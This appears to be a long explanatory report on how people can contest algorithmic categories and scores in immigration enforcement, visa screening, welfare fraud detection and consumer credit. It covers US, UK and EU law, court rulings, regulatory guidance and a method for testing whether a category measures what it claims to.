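ICE denied having a no-release policy, noting that 2,108 of its 2,477 New York arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not shown that this share jumped around 2017, and that arrests of people without criminal backgrounds had risen. ICE also said that detainees could go to an immigration judge. According to the complaint, they waited weeks or months for a hearing, after which about 40% got bond. Hellerstein thought a later hearing did not make up for the time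 they had already spent detained.

He barred the office from applying release practices stricter than those it had used before June 2017. He based the order on the immigration statute and ICE's own regulations, which require an individual decision, so he did not need to rely on the Constitution. The order excluded anyone whose bond application an immigration judge had already heard, including both named plaintiffs.

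The evidence was a dataset the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained through a separate public-records lawsuit. No detainee could have proved the pattern from her own papers, and the statute bars courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgment in a single case. The remedy may also be hard to repeat. Congress has restricted class-wide injunctions against the operation of the detention provisions. Hellerstein reasoned that an order to follow the law fell outside that restriction, but the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez (2022).

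While ICE officials chose what this tool could recommend, the agency's "Hurricane Score" is closer to a learned category because a machine-learning model estimates how likely a person under supervision is to abscond. The Department of Homeland Security listed it in its 2024 inventory of AI systems. Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, describes another tool, Asylum Text Analytics, which scans asylum applications for shared wording that might indicate fraud. Two honest applicants who used the same translator or volunteer might well share wording, and they could easily explain why, but only if someone told them about the flag.

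### Student records and the bulk name search

In spring 2025, ICE ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database. An official later testified that the search produced about 6,400 hits. ICE then terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the system that universities and the government use to track students' immigration status. The category was "appears in a criminal records check", which included people whose charges prosecutors had dropped, among them a student in Texas once cited for reckless driving.

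Many students heard the news from university staff who happened to check the system. The recorded reason was that the person had been "identified in criminal records check and/or has had their VISA revoked". The student can't tell from this which part applies to her, which is the same defect as in Idaho's second Medicaid notice.

Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in dozens of them ordered ICE to restore the records temporarily. Most of the judges relied on the regulations that limit when ICE may end a student's status, and some also found a likely due process violation. The government argued that terminating a SEVIS record did not end anyone's lawful status, much as Idaho had argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. But students had lost permission to work, and universities had told some to stop attending class. On April 25 the government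 announced that it would restore the records. In May, Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California, barred the government from arresting students or ending their status on this basis while the case continued.

These challenges overturned wrong decisions within weeks. They succeeded partly because the category was so crude that a student could rebut it with one court document. ICE issued a new policy that expanded the listed grounds for terminating a record, so the same student might have a weaker case next time.

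### Britain's visa streams and removal queue

From 2015 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Nationality was one factor, and the ministry kept a secret list of nationalities that raised the risk rating. Officials spent more time on red applications and refused more of them, but applicants did not learn their color.

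The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the Home Office's tool as discriminatory. They also argued that it reinforced its own results, because refusals made a nationality look riskier, which led to more scrutiny of later applicants of that nationality. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before any hearing, so no court ruled on the claims. It promised a redesign without accepting them. The challenge ended the use of the category for everyone, but the withdrawal did not itself reverse any past refusal.

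A later Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which people officials should pursue for removal and other enforcement. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it in 2024 after a long freedom-of-information dispute. The documents showed that the tool could use health markers, ethnicity and criminal records. They also showed that officials had to write a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, which makes it easier to defer to the tool. The Home Office calls it a rules-based workflow tool and says that a person reviews every recommendation. The people it ranks do not receive the ranking, and no one is known to have overturned one.

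### Estimating an asylum seeker's age from a photograph

A young asylum seeker whom officials classify as an adult may end up in adult housing or detention. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would test facial age estimation and aimed to start using it in age assessments during 2026. The software is a neural network that converts a photograph into a learned representation and then into an estimated age, so no one can say which features of a boy's face led to an estimate of 19.

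In 2024 the US standards institute NIST reported an average error of 3.1 years for the best age-estimation algorithm it had tested on visa photographs. An estimate of 19 is therefore weak evidence against a boy who says he is 17, since the two-year difference is smaller than the average error. It would be stronger evidence against a man who says he is 35.

Yet this category may be easier to contest than the New York risk rating, even though the model is far more opaque. Whether the boy is under 18 is a question of fact, and he can support his claim with a birth certificate, school records or a social worker's assessment. In R (A) v Croydon (2009), the UK Supreme Court held that if a child's age is in dispute, the court must decide it for itself, not just ask whether the local authority was reasonable. A judge can therefore disregard the photograph. The boy still needs a lawyer, and he needs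 to know that officials used an estimate and what it was.

### The EU court's ruling on self-learning systems

A European judgment goes further than any of these cases in connecting a model's opacity with the right to challenge it. Under an EU directive, airlines must send booking data to a police unit in each member state, which screens passengers for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of the law. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

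Software first screens the data against police databases or "pre-determined" criteria. A member of staff must then review any hit before the unit passes it on. The judges emphasized this review because the software makes so many mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, at least five of every six people it flagged were false matches.

They then reasoned that the word "pre-determined" excludes machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They added that if the technology is opaque, it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged someone, which would make the staff review pointless. Opacity could also deprive the passenger of the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, especially if she wanted to show that the result was discriminatory.

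The rest of the judgment sets out what a challenge requires. The criteria must include facts that count for a passenger as well as against her, and they must not put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if they are worded neutrally. Staff need objective standards for reviewing hits. The unit must keep records and may forward a hit only if the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. Authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's result.

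The passenger need not see the criteria during the administrative stage, but she must understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operates. She must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

#### How far the ruling reaches

Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, reads this as a de facto ban on machine learning in passenger screening. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls its exact scope debatable but finds that it clearly requires meaningful human intervention. The second view is safer because most deployed models do not modify themselves. If engineers train a network, test it and then fix its weights, a government can say that its criteria are pre-determined, even though nobody can state them.

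The argument about remedies is harder for a government to avoid, because a fixed network can be just as opaque as one that is still learning. A state that cannot tell a court why its software flagged a passenger will struggle to produce "all the grounds", whatever kind of model it used. But the judges were interpreting one directive on police screening. Lawyers can use the reasoning in visa and asylum cases, because Article 47 applies wherever member states implement EU law, but they cannot assume that the ruling bans a particular model there. Article 47 does not bind the United States or, since Brexit, the United Kingdom.

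### The EU's travel authorization screening

The next test is likely to be the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which will require visitors who do not need a visa to apply online before they travel. It was not in operation in late 2026. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* found that the European Commission had set no start date, and in October Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) described a launch that year as unlikely.

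*The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, a chapter of the governing regulation, defines the screening rules as a profiling algorithm that compares each application with risk indicators. An indicator may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation. Officials derive the risks partly from statistics on groups with unusually high rates of overstaying or being turned away at the border. An indicator such as "men aged 18 to 25 from a certain city with no higher education" would be a learned category stated in words.

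The regulation forbids indicators based solely on sex or age, or on information revealing race, ethnic origin or religion. But it allows nationality and city, which can be proxies for these last three. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the Dutch data protection authority had questioned whether profiling in a related system, for short-stay visa decisions, was proportionate and whether it might be discriminatory. ETIAS may also repeat the feedback loop that campaigners alleged in Britain, because its indicators are based partly on statistics about earlier refusals of travel authorization.

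A hit on an indicator will send the application to a national official, who is not allowed to refuse it automatically on that basis. A refused traveler can appeal in the country that refused her. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, argue that such remedies have not adapted well enough to decisions made with algorithms. An advisory board on fundamental rights has tried to address this with guidance that, according to Riehle (2025) in *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, covers clear reasons, access to the file, and transparency when a refusal relies on profiling. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, the board can only make recommendations. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, reported that in April 2026 the board was still discussing how to evaluate the screening rules.

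### When there is no decision to appeal

The streaming tool, the removal queue and an ETIAS hit do not formally decide anything, and a government can truthfully say that an official made each refusal. But sorting can change the outcome of a case even if every official does the job properly.

Suppose a visa office receives 1,000 applications from each of two countries, and 100 in each group contain a flaw that justifies refusal. The office gives every application from country A a close check, which finds 90 of the flaws, and every application from country B a quick check, which finds 30. Applicants from A are then three times as likely to be refused. Each refused applicant submitted a flawed application, so each would lose an appeal. Only someone who compared the two groups could see the unfairness. If the office bases next year's risk ratings on refusals, the results will seem to justify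 rating country A as the higher risk. A close check also gives officials more chances to mistake an innocent discrepancy for a lie.

A student at the back of a queue may miss the start of her course even if her application is eventually approved. US law allows people to sue over unreasonable delay, but courts are reluctant to move one applicant ahead of others who are also waiting. That reluctance makes sense if the order of the queue is fair, but the student disputes that it is.

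Courts have some ways around the lack of a formal decision. US judges normally review only "final" agency action, meaning the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. A flag rarely qualifies. Hellerstein nevertheless found ICE's unwritten policy final because of its effects. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A visa rating that officers nearly always follow looks similar, but the applicant would have to show how often officers depart from it, and only the government has those figures.

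An agency could make its sorting contestable without allowing an appeal against every flag. It could record why it flagged a file, disclose the flag in any refusal, and set a time limit after which an official must decide the case whatever its rating. It could also check a random sample of unflagged applications as closely as the flagged ones. In the example above, the sample would show that country B's applications contain just as many flaws, and the office would have to find another reason for treating A differently or stop doing so.

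### The case for secrecy and speed

Governments have a good reason for secrecy when they use a system to find people who want to avoid it. If smugglers learn that a particular route and payment method lead to a search, they will change both. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a related argument, that exempting some groups would help people avoid the checks, when it allowed states to screen all passengers on flights into and out of the EU.

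This argument is much weaker for nationality or age, which an applicant cannot change. Disclosure still carries some risk, because a smuggling network could recruit people with other passports. But it is hard to see what a smuggler gains when an ordinary applicant learns that her file contains somebody else's conviction. The EU court's approach, which lets the agency withhold the criteria at first but not from a reviewing judge, protects most of what needs protecting, but it depends on the person knowing enough to bring a case.

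Frankel expects US agencies to have fewer staff and longer queues, and thinks they may need AI to give eligible people an answer in time. He points out that human immigration decisions are also often arbitrary and unexplained. He hopes software will protect routine decisions from political pressure, but the New York risk tool he discusses is evidence against this. ICE changed what the tool could recommend, and the public needed years and a records lawsuit to establish the effect.

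Backlogs justify faster approvals but are a poor reason for faster refusals, because a mistaken refusal leads to an appeal or a new application and may separate a family in the meantime. Frankel himself observes that the Department of Homeland Security has used AI mostly for enforcement and for finding grounds to deny. An agency could instead use a score only to approve straightforward cases and send the rest to officials without a risk label. That would save much of the time and leave fewer people with a hidden category to challenge, although officials would soon realize that the software had not approved any of the cases they received.

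## Working out what a refused borrower must be told

Ines cannot use the due process arguments that succeeded in Idaho and Florida, because her bank is a private company. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments restrict only the federal government and the states. In Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison (1974), a Pennsylvania woman argued that her electricity company owed her notice and a hearing before it cut off her power. The state licensed and closely regulated the company, but the Supreme Court held that the shutoff was not an act of the state. By the same reasoning, a bank's license does not turn its loan refusals into government action.

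US statutes require a lender to give a refused borrower specific reasons, at least if she asks, whereas Florida's Medicaid recipients had to sue to get theirs. But no federal credit statute gives her a hearing, and a lender can meet its duty to explain without reconsidering the loan. European law gives borrowers a right to have a person review some automated decisions.

### The reasons a US lender must give

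The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice, which tells the applicant that the lender has refused her credit or worsened her terms. The lender must either include its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

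Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards. Ines's bank could not tell her only that 0.77 is below 0.80, even though that is true. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

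The CFPB provides a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but a lender may rely on it only if the listed reasons are the real ones. If a bank considers references only from other banks, for example, it should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's broader "insufficient credit references". In Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp. (1983), a federal appeals court similarly faulted a car lender for using a stock phrase about credit references when it had a more precise reason.

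These duties have two limits that matter to Ines. First, the lender does not have to explain how a factor lowered her score or why it predicts repayment. If it gives "length of residence" as a reason, it does not have to justify treating recent movers as worse risks. Second, the lender does not have to state the figure it used. If it refused her because of her debt ratio, it could give the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the sample form. Ines might then suspect a mistake, but she would not see the 45% or the loan she has paid off. The Florida court found a similar omission unconstitutional in a Medicaid notice.

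### The CFPB's guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender that cannot explain a model's refusals therefore cannot lawfully use that model to make them. The circular also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check whether the approximation is accurate.

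The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how specific the reasons must be, using the example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. "Purchasing history" would probably not be enough, and the lender would probably need to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. If an algorithm refuses someone because of his profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough either, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future income.

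The shopping example has a precedent. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission sued the card company CompuCredit, alleging that it had reduced customers' credit limits for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer who was told only that the reason was "purchasing history" would not have known to explain that she had gone to the pawn shop to buy a guitar.

The same reasoning would rule out "account activity" as a reason for refusing Ines. Lenders usually use a model's named inputs to produce short standard phrases called reason codes, but an embedding has no named inputs.

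#### What survived the withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought explained that the agency would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. He did not identify any legal error in either circular, and he described the withdrawals as not necessarily final.

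The withdrawal left lenders' legal duties in place, because those duties come from ECOA, Regulation B and its official commentary, all of which still require specific reasons. The circulars had never created any law, and the 2023 circular stated that it had no power to impose legal requirements on lenders. The "insufficient bank references" example still stands because it comes from an appendix to the regulation. The "purchasing history" example no longer has the agency's support, but a lawyer can still offer its reasoning to a court, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, recommends.

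Enforcement has changed more, because the CFPB announced that it would give low priority to pursuing companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other regulators can still act, and a borrower can sue under ECOA for her losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her legal fees. But if Ines won a case about a vague notice, she would usually get money and perhaps a better notice rather than the car loan.

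### Disputing a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives borrowers more help with recorded facts. Suppose the bank found the paid-off loan in a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories and sells them to lenders. If the report contributed to the refusal, the bank must name the bureau and tell Ines that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute its contents.

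If the bank used a credit score in refusing Ines, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. It normally lists no more than four, in order of their effect, but must add the number of recent credit inquiries if that was a key factor. These factors may differ from the reasons for the refusal, which ECOA requires the bank to give. For example, her bureau score could be low mainly because her credit history is short, even though the bank refused her because of her debt ratio. Under Regulation B's commentary, listing the key factors therefore does not satisfy ECOA.

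Once Ines disputes the loan, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete the entry if the entry is wrong or cannot be verified, so Ines does not have to prove that the loan is gone. This is the nearest thing to a right of reversal in US credit law, but it applies only to the record. Not every dispute leads to a correction, and even when one does, the bank does not have to reopen the application, so Ines must apply again.

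The right also covers only credit reports, and FCRA does not treat a bank's record of its own dealings with a customer as one. This leaves a large gap for networks like the one Braithwaite and colleagues described at Nubank, which learn from the bank's own transaction data. If the error is in those records, Ines still gets the reasons ECOA requires, but she has no FCRA right to make the bank investigate. Even with a bureau's report, she can dispute only the information in it, for example by showing that she has repaid a loan. She cannot use the process to argue that people who move often are not a risk group.

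### Challenging a category after the 2026 rule

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognized a way to challenge the category itself. Under the "effects test", also called disparate impact, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless another practice would meet that need about as well with less disparity.

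Suppose Ines's bank has a network that gives low scores to people whose wages arrive irregularly, and that this group includes 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants. Under the effects test, the applicants would prove the difference and the bank would reply that irregular pay predicts default. The applicants could then show that counting missed payments predicts default almost as well and produces a much smaller gap. If they won, the bank might have to stop using the grouping for everyone, without anyone having to show why the network had formed it.

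The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, removed the effects test and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for it. The new commentary, which Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes in full, still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic.

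This standard is hard to meet for a learned category. An engineer who trains a network to predict the next transaction has not chosen to group people by irregular pay, let alone by race. The bank might later test the network, discover that the grouping tracks race, and keep using it. Whether that counts as intention is uncertain. In a constitutional case, Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court required proof that a legislature had acted because of a rule's effect on women, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply the same idea to lenders, proof that a bank knew about the disparity will not be enough, and intention will be even harder to prove against a bank that never ran the test.

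NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that the rule left adverse action notices unchanged. Ines can still demand the reasons for her refusal and object that they are false, or allege that the bank treated her worse because of her race or sex. The change affects people who accept that the bank applied its category correctly but argue that the category should not exist.

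Even the old test covered only some of those arguments, because it protected only the groups that ECOA lists, and people on term contracts are not one of them. ECOA would not have helped Ines argue that falling ninety days behind once is a poor measure of creditworthiness unless the measure disproportionately harmed a protected group. As a narrow exception, Regulation B does require a scoring system that uses age as a predictive factor to be statistically sound.

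#### The argument over ECOA's text

The CFPB bases its case on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims also refer to the effects of a practice, but the agency finds no such language in ECOA. It adds that fear of liability could push lenders to consider race when they design their policies, or deter them from trying new methods.

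Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" when it first recognized disparate impact, in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), and that a 1976 Senate report on ECOA invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices. They add that the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no effects language. The CFPB answers that a closely connected section of that act does have effects language, while ECOA has nothing similar.

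The textual argument is serious, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. According to comments the agency summarized, only the Ninth Circuit has squarely allowed these claims, though the Sixth and D.C. Circuits have assumed they exist. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), courts do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. That helps the rule's opponents, but it also means they cannot win merely by showing that regulators held the opposite view for fifty years.

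Two lawsuits are under way. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies that advise lenders on fair lending sued in Washington on May 27. They object, among other things, to the agency's procedure and the acting director's appointment, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). These plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will run until January 12, 2027, and that the losing side will probably appeal, possibly as far as the Supreme Court. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other case in federal district court in Boston on October 29.

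#### Other ways to attack a category

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims about mortgages and other home loans under the Fair Housing Act. Ines wants a car loan, so she would have to rely on state law. New York's financial regulator wrote to lenders on the day the CFPB published its rule, reminding them that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal under state statute. Claims may also be possible in Illinois, New Jersey and Massachusetts.

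Massachusetts has already used its law against a learned model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the attorney general's allegations about its automated underwriting. The model's inputs included the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general alleged disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A borrower whose college had a high default rate could have checked her file carefully and found nothing to correct. She needed someone to challenge the category itself, and the state could obtain the evidence much more easily than she could.

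### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates personal data rather than credit, so it applies to lenders, credit bureaus and most public bodies. Article 15 entitles a person to a copy of the data an organization holds about her and any available information about its source. The organization normally has one month to reply. If Ines lived in Vienna, she could ask for her file, find the paid-off loan and require a correction under Article 16, even if the error were in the bank's own records.

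Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the borrower can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

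#### When a score is a decision

Credit bureaus could easily get around these articles by saying that they produced only a score and that the lender made the decision. The lender could then say that it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

A lender refused a German woman a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that otherwise the person could not get an explanation from the only company able to give one.

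The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. Article 22 may not apply if an officer considers the score along with an interview and bank statements, and often departs from it. Ines's bank would have trouble arguing this. It produced the score itself, and if its officer cannot approve anyone below 0.80, that officer's signature adds no human judgment to the decision.

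#### What the explanation must contain

In February 2025, the court considered what the explanation must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit bureau that ran the check gave her some information, but it seemed to show that her credit was good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

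The court held that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, so Ines could still get advice about her address that doesn't mention the paid-off loan. But the court connected the explanation to her ability to check her data and contest the decision. Someone who asks for both the explanation and the underlying data has a much better chance of finding the error than someone who gets only the explanation.

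For an embedding, "actually applied" may be the hardest part of the ruling to satisfy. A lender could not meet it with a plausible story made up afterward. But the court did not have to decide how closely an approximate explanation must match a neural network, and a lender could argue that testing a few changes to the customer's data is all the court required.

Austrian law generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Idaho's Medicaid participants also needed a judge to overcome a claim of secrecy. The European procedure at least has someone independent examine the information without requiring the borrower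 to know what is in it.

#### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing how both articles work. Its version of Article 22 would let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also let organizations refuse or charge for access requests they consider abusive because the person is making them for a purpose other than data protection.

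The second change could affect many refused borrowers, who usually want their data because they want the loan. People do not have to give a reason for requesting a free first copy of their data, under a 2023 ruling about a patient who wanted his dental records for a possible claim against his dentist. If a lender could question a borrower's motive, it would have a new way to delay her challenge.

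### SCHUFA's simpler score

In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that consumers can calculate for themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria, including late payments, the age of the person's oldest bank account, recent loans and time at the current address. People can see how many points they received for each criterion.

SCHUFA thus replaced an opaque score with a readable one instead of adding an explanation to the old formula. Customers can find incorrect entries much more easily this way. For example, a customer who has lived in the same flat for ten years will notice if she received the points for a newcomer. Recent movers can also see that they get fewer points, and object.

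With the new score, a customer who really did move last month can see exactly why she lost points, but she still has no right to get them back if she objects. She also needs to know which score the lender used, since the lender may have combined SCHUFA's points with its own model. Still, the change is evidence that a large credit bureau can do business with a formula its customers understand, which weakens the claim that useful credit scores have to be secret.

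### Newer European rules on AI and consumer credit

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. A person can use it if a decision relied on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and she considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and it does not entitle anyone to a review.

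Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which for credit scoring would then apply from December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the proposal's wording did not change its date. A lender could still argue that the Article 86 right cannot apply until the rules that define a high-risk system do.

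The revised Consumer Credit Directive may be more useful to a borrower like Ines. EU countries had to apply their national versions from November 20, 2026. If a lender uses any automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer, she can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. She does not have to prove that the process was solely automated. The lender may still confirm the refusal, and the directive does not guarantee that the reviewer will look at anything beyond the same score.

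| Regime | Reasons | Data | Human review | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The specific, principal reasons for the refusal | No general right to the file | None | No right to the loan; a court may award damages or other relief |
| FCRA | The key factors behind a credit score used in the refusal | A free copy of the credit report | The bureau investigates a disputed entry; nobody has to review the loan decision | The bureau corrects or deletes the entry; the lender need not reconsider |
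| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | For solely automated decisions, the procedure and principles actually applied | A copy of personal data and available information on its source | On request, for automated decisions made under a contract or with consent | A right to contest the decision, but not to a different result |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation of the automated assessment | The kinds of data considered, if a credit database led to the refusal | On request, if the lender used automated processing | The lender must review the decision but may confirm it |
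| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None | None |

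## Listing the categories a system applies and testing what they measure

The rights to reasons and explanations in US and European law depend on an organization knowing what its own categories mean, and not every organization does. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, and one of its inputs was a numerical code for the language a person spoke. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found that many people had the code "0". These people were more likely than others to fall in the high-risk group, but the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant, so no official could have told them why.

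An organization therefore needs an inventory of its categories before anyone can contest them.

### What goes into the inventory

The inventory should list every target label, score band, threshold and derived feature (an input that staff or software calculate from other records). It should also list clusters, which are groups of similar records that some programs form and usually identify by number, and any groupings that someone has found inside an embedding.

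For each category, the organization records how the system defines it, who chose it, what it stands for and what happens to people because of it. It records who chose the category because the design of software can matter as much as the text of the rule it implements, as the data scientist Eli Talbert argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026).

Here is an entry for an invented city that scores its welfare recipients for fraud.

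| Item | Definition | Who chose it | What it stands for | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target label: "fraud" | A past investigation that ended in a cut or a repayment | The contractor's data team | Deliberate deception | People who resemble those cases get high scores |
| Derived feature: "frequent mover" | Three or more addresses in 24 months | An analyst at the contractor | A risk that the address on file is out of date | Adds up to 0.06 to the score |
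| Cluster 7 | 1,900 people with similar payment dates and office visits | Nobody; a program formed it | Unknown; staff read 50 files and found mostly shift workers | Adds up to 0.09 to the score |
| Score band: "high risk" | 0.70 to 1.00 | The head of enforcement | A strong chance of fraud | The caseworker sees the label |
| Threshold: 0.70 | The score that about 40 people exceed each month | The head of enforcement | The number of home visits that staff can make | A home visit, and up to 14 days without payment |

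Suppose Samira, one of the recipients, has moved three times in two years because her landlords kept selling the homes she rented, and she told the city each time. This entry lets her argue that "frequent mover" stands for an outdated address and that hers is current. Otherwise, she would know only that an investigator came to her home and her money is late.

The entry also exposes problems that no appeal has raised. The "fraud" label includes honest mistakes. The threshold depends on staffing, so if the city hired two more investigators and lowered the threshold, more people would become "high risk" without doing anything differently. The city cannot say what Cluster 7 stands for, and it should stop using the cluster until it can.

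### Testing a category, step by step

Once the inventory lists what a category is meant to measure, someone can test whether the category measures it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts a method for doing this from the social sciences. The method starts with a construct that nobody can observe directly, such as need or creditworthiness. The paper traces many unfair results to a mismatch between the construct and the data recorded in its place.

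One main example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. According to Chicago Booth, patients who scored in the 97th percentile or above were enrolled automatically, and for those from the 55th to the 96th, the patient's doctor had a say in the decision. The program was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much patients' care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with patients' actual health.

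Jacobs and Wallach would begin with reliability, meaning that the same person should get about the same result if nothing relevant has changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which is better evidence of a fault in the measure than of a change in his teaching. Britain's Universal Credit benefit had a similar fault. It counted income over a rolling month, so a person paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The developers could have found this by moving the start date and checking whether the income figure changed.

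They then divide construct validity into seven tests, which the health algorithm illustrates well:

1. Face validity asks whether the results look plausible. Cost passes, because sick people usually do cost more. This test can rule out an absurd measure, but it can't establish a good one.
2. Content validity asks whether people agree on what the construct means, whether the measure includes everything relevant and nothing else, and whether it combines the parts correctly. Cost fails here because it reflects access to care as well as illness.
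3. Convergent validity asks whether the measure agrees with other, established measures. This can give false comfort, since two scores based on cost would agree with each other and share the same flaw.
4. Discriminant validity asks whether the measure is picking up something else. Only 17.7% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, although racial disparities in health would lead one to expect a higher share.
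5. Predictive validity asks whether the measure predicts related facts that the model did not use. This differs from accuracy on the target label. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, so the same score meant different levels of need.
6. Hypothesis validity asks whether well-supported findings still hold under the measure. If income stands for social position, for example, poorer people should have worse health. Wealthy students with low incomes are an exception, and they show that income misses family wealth.
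7. Consequential validity asks what using the measure does to people. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

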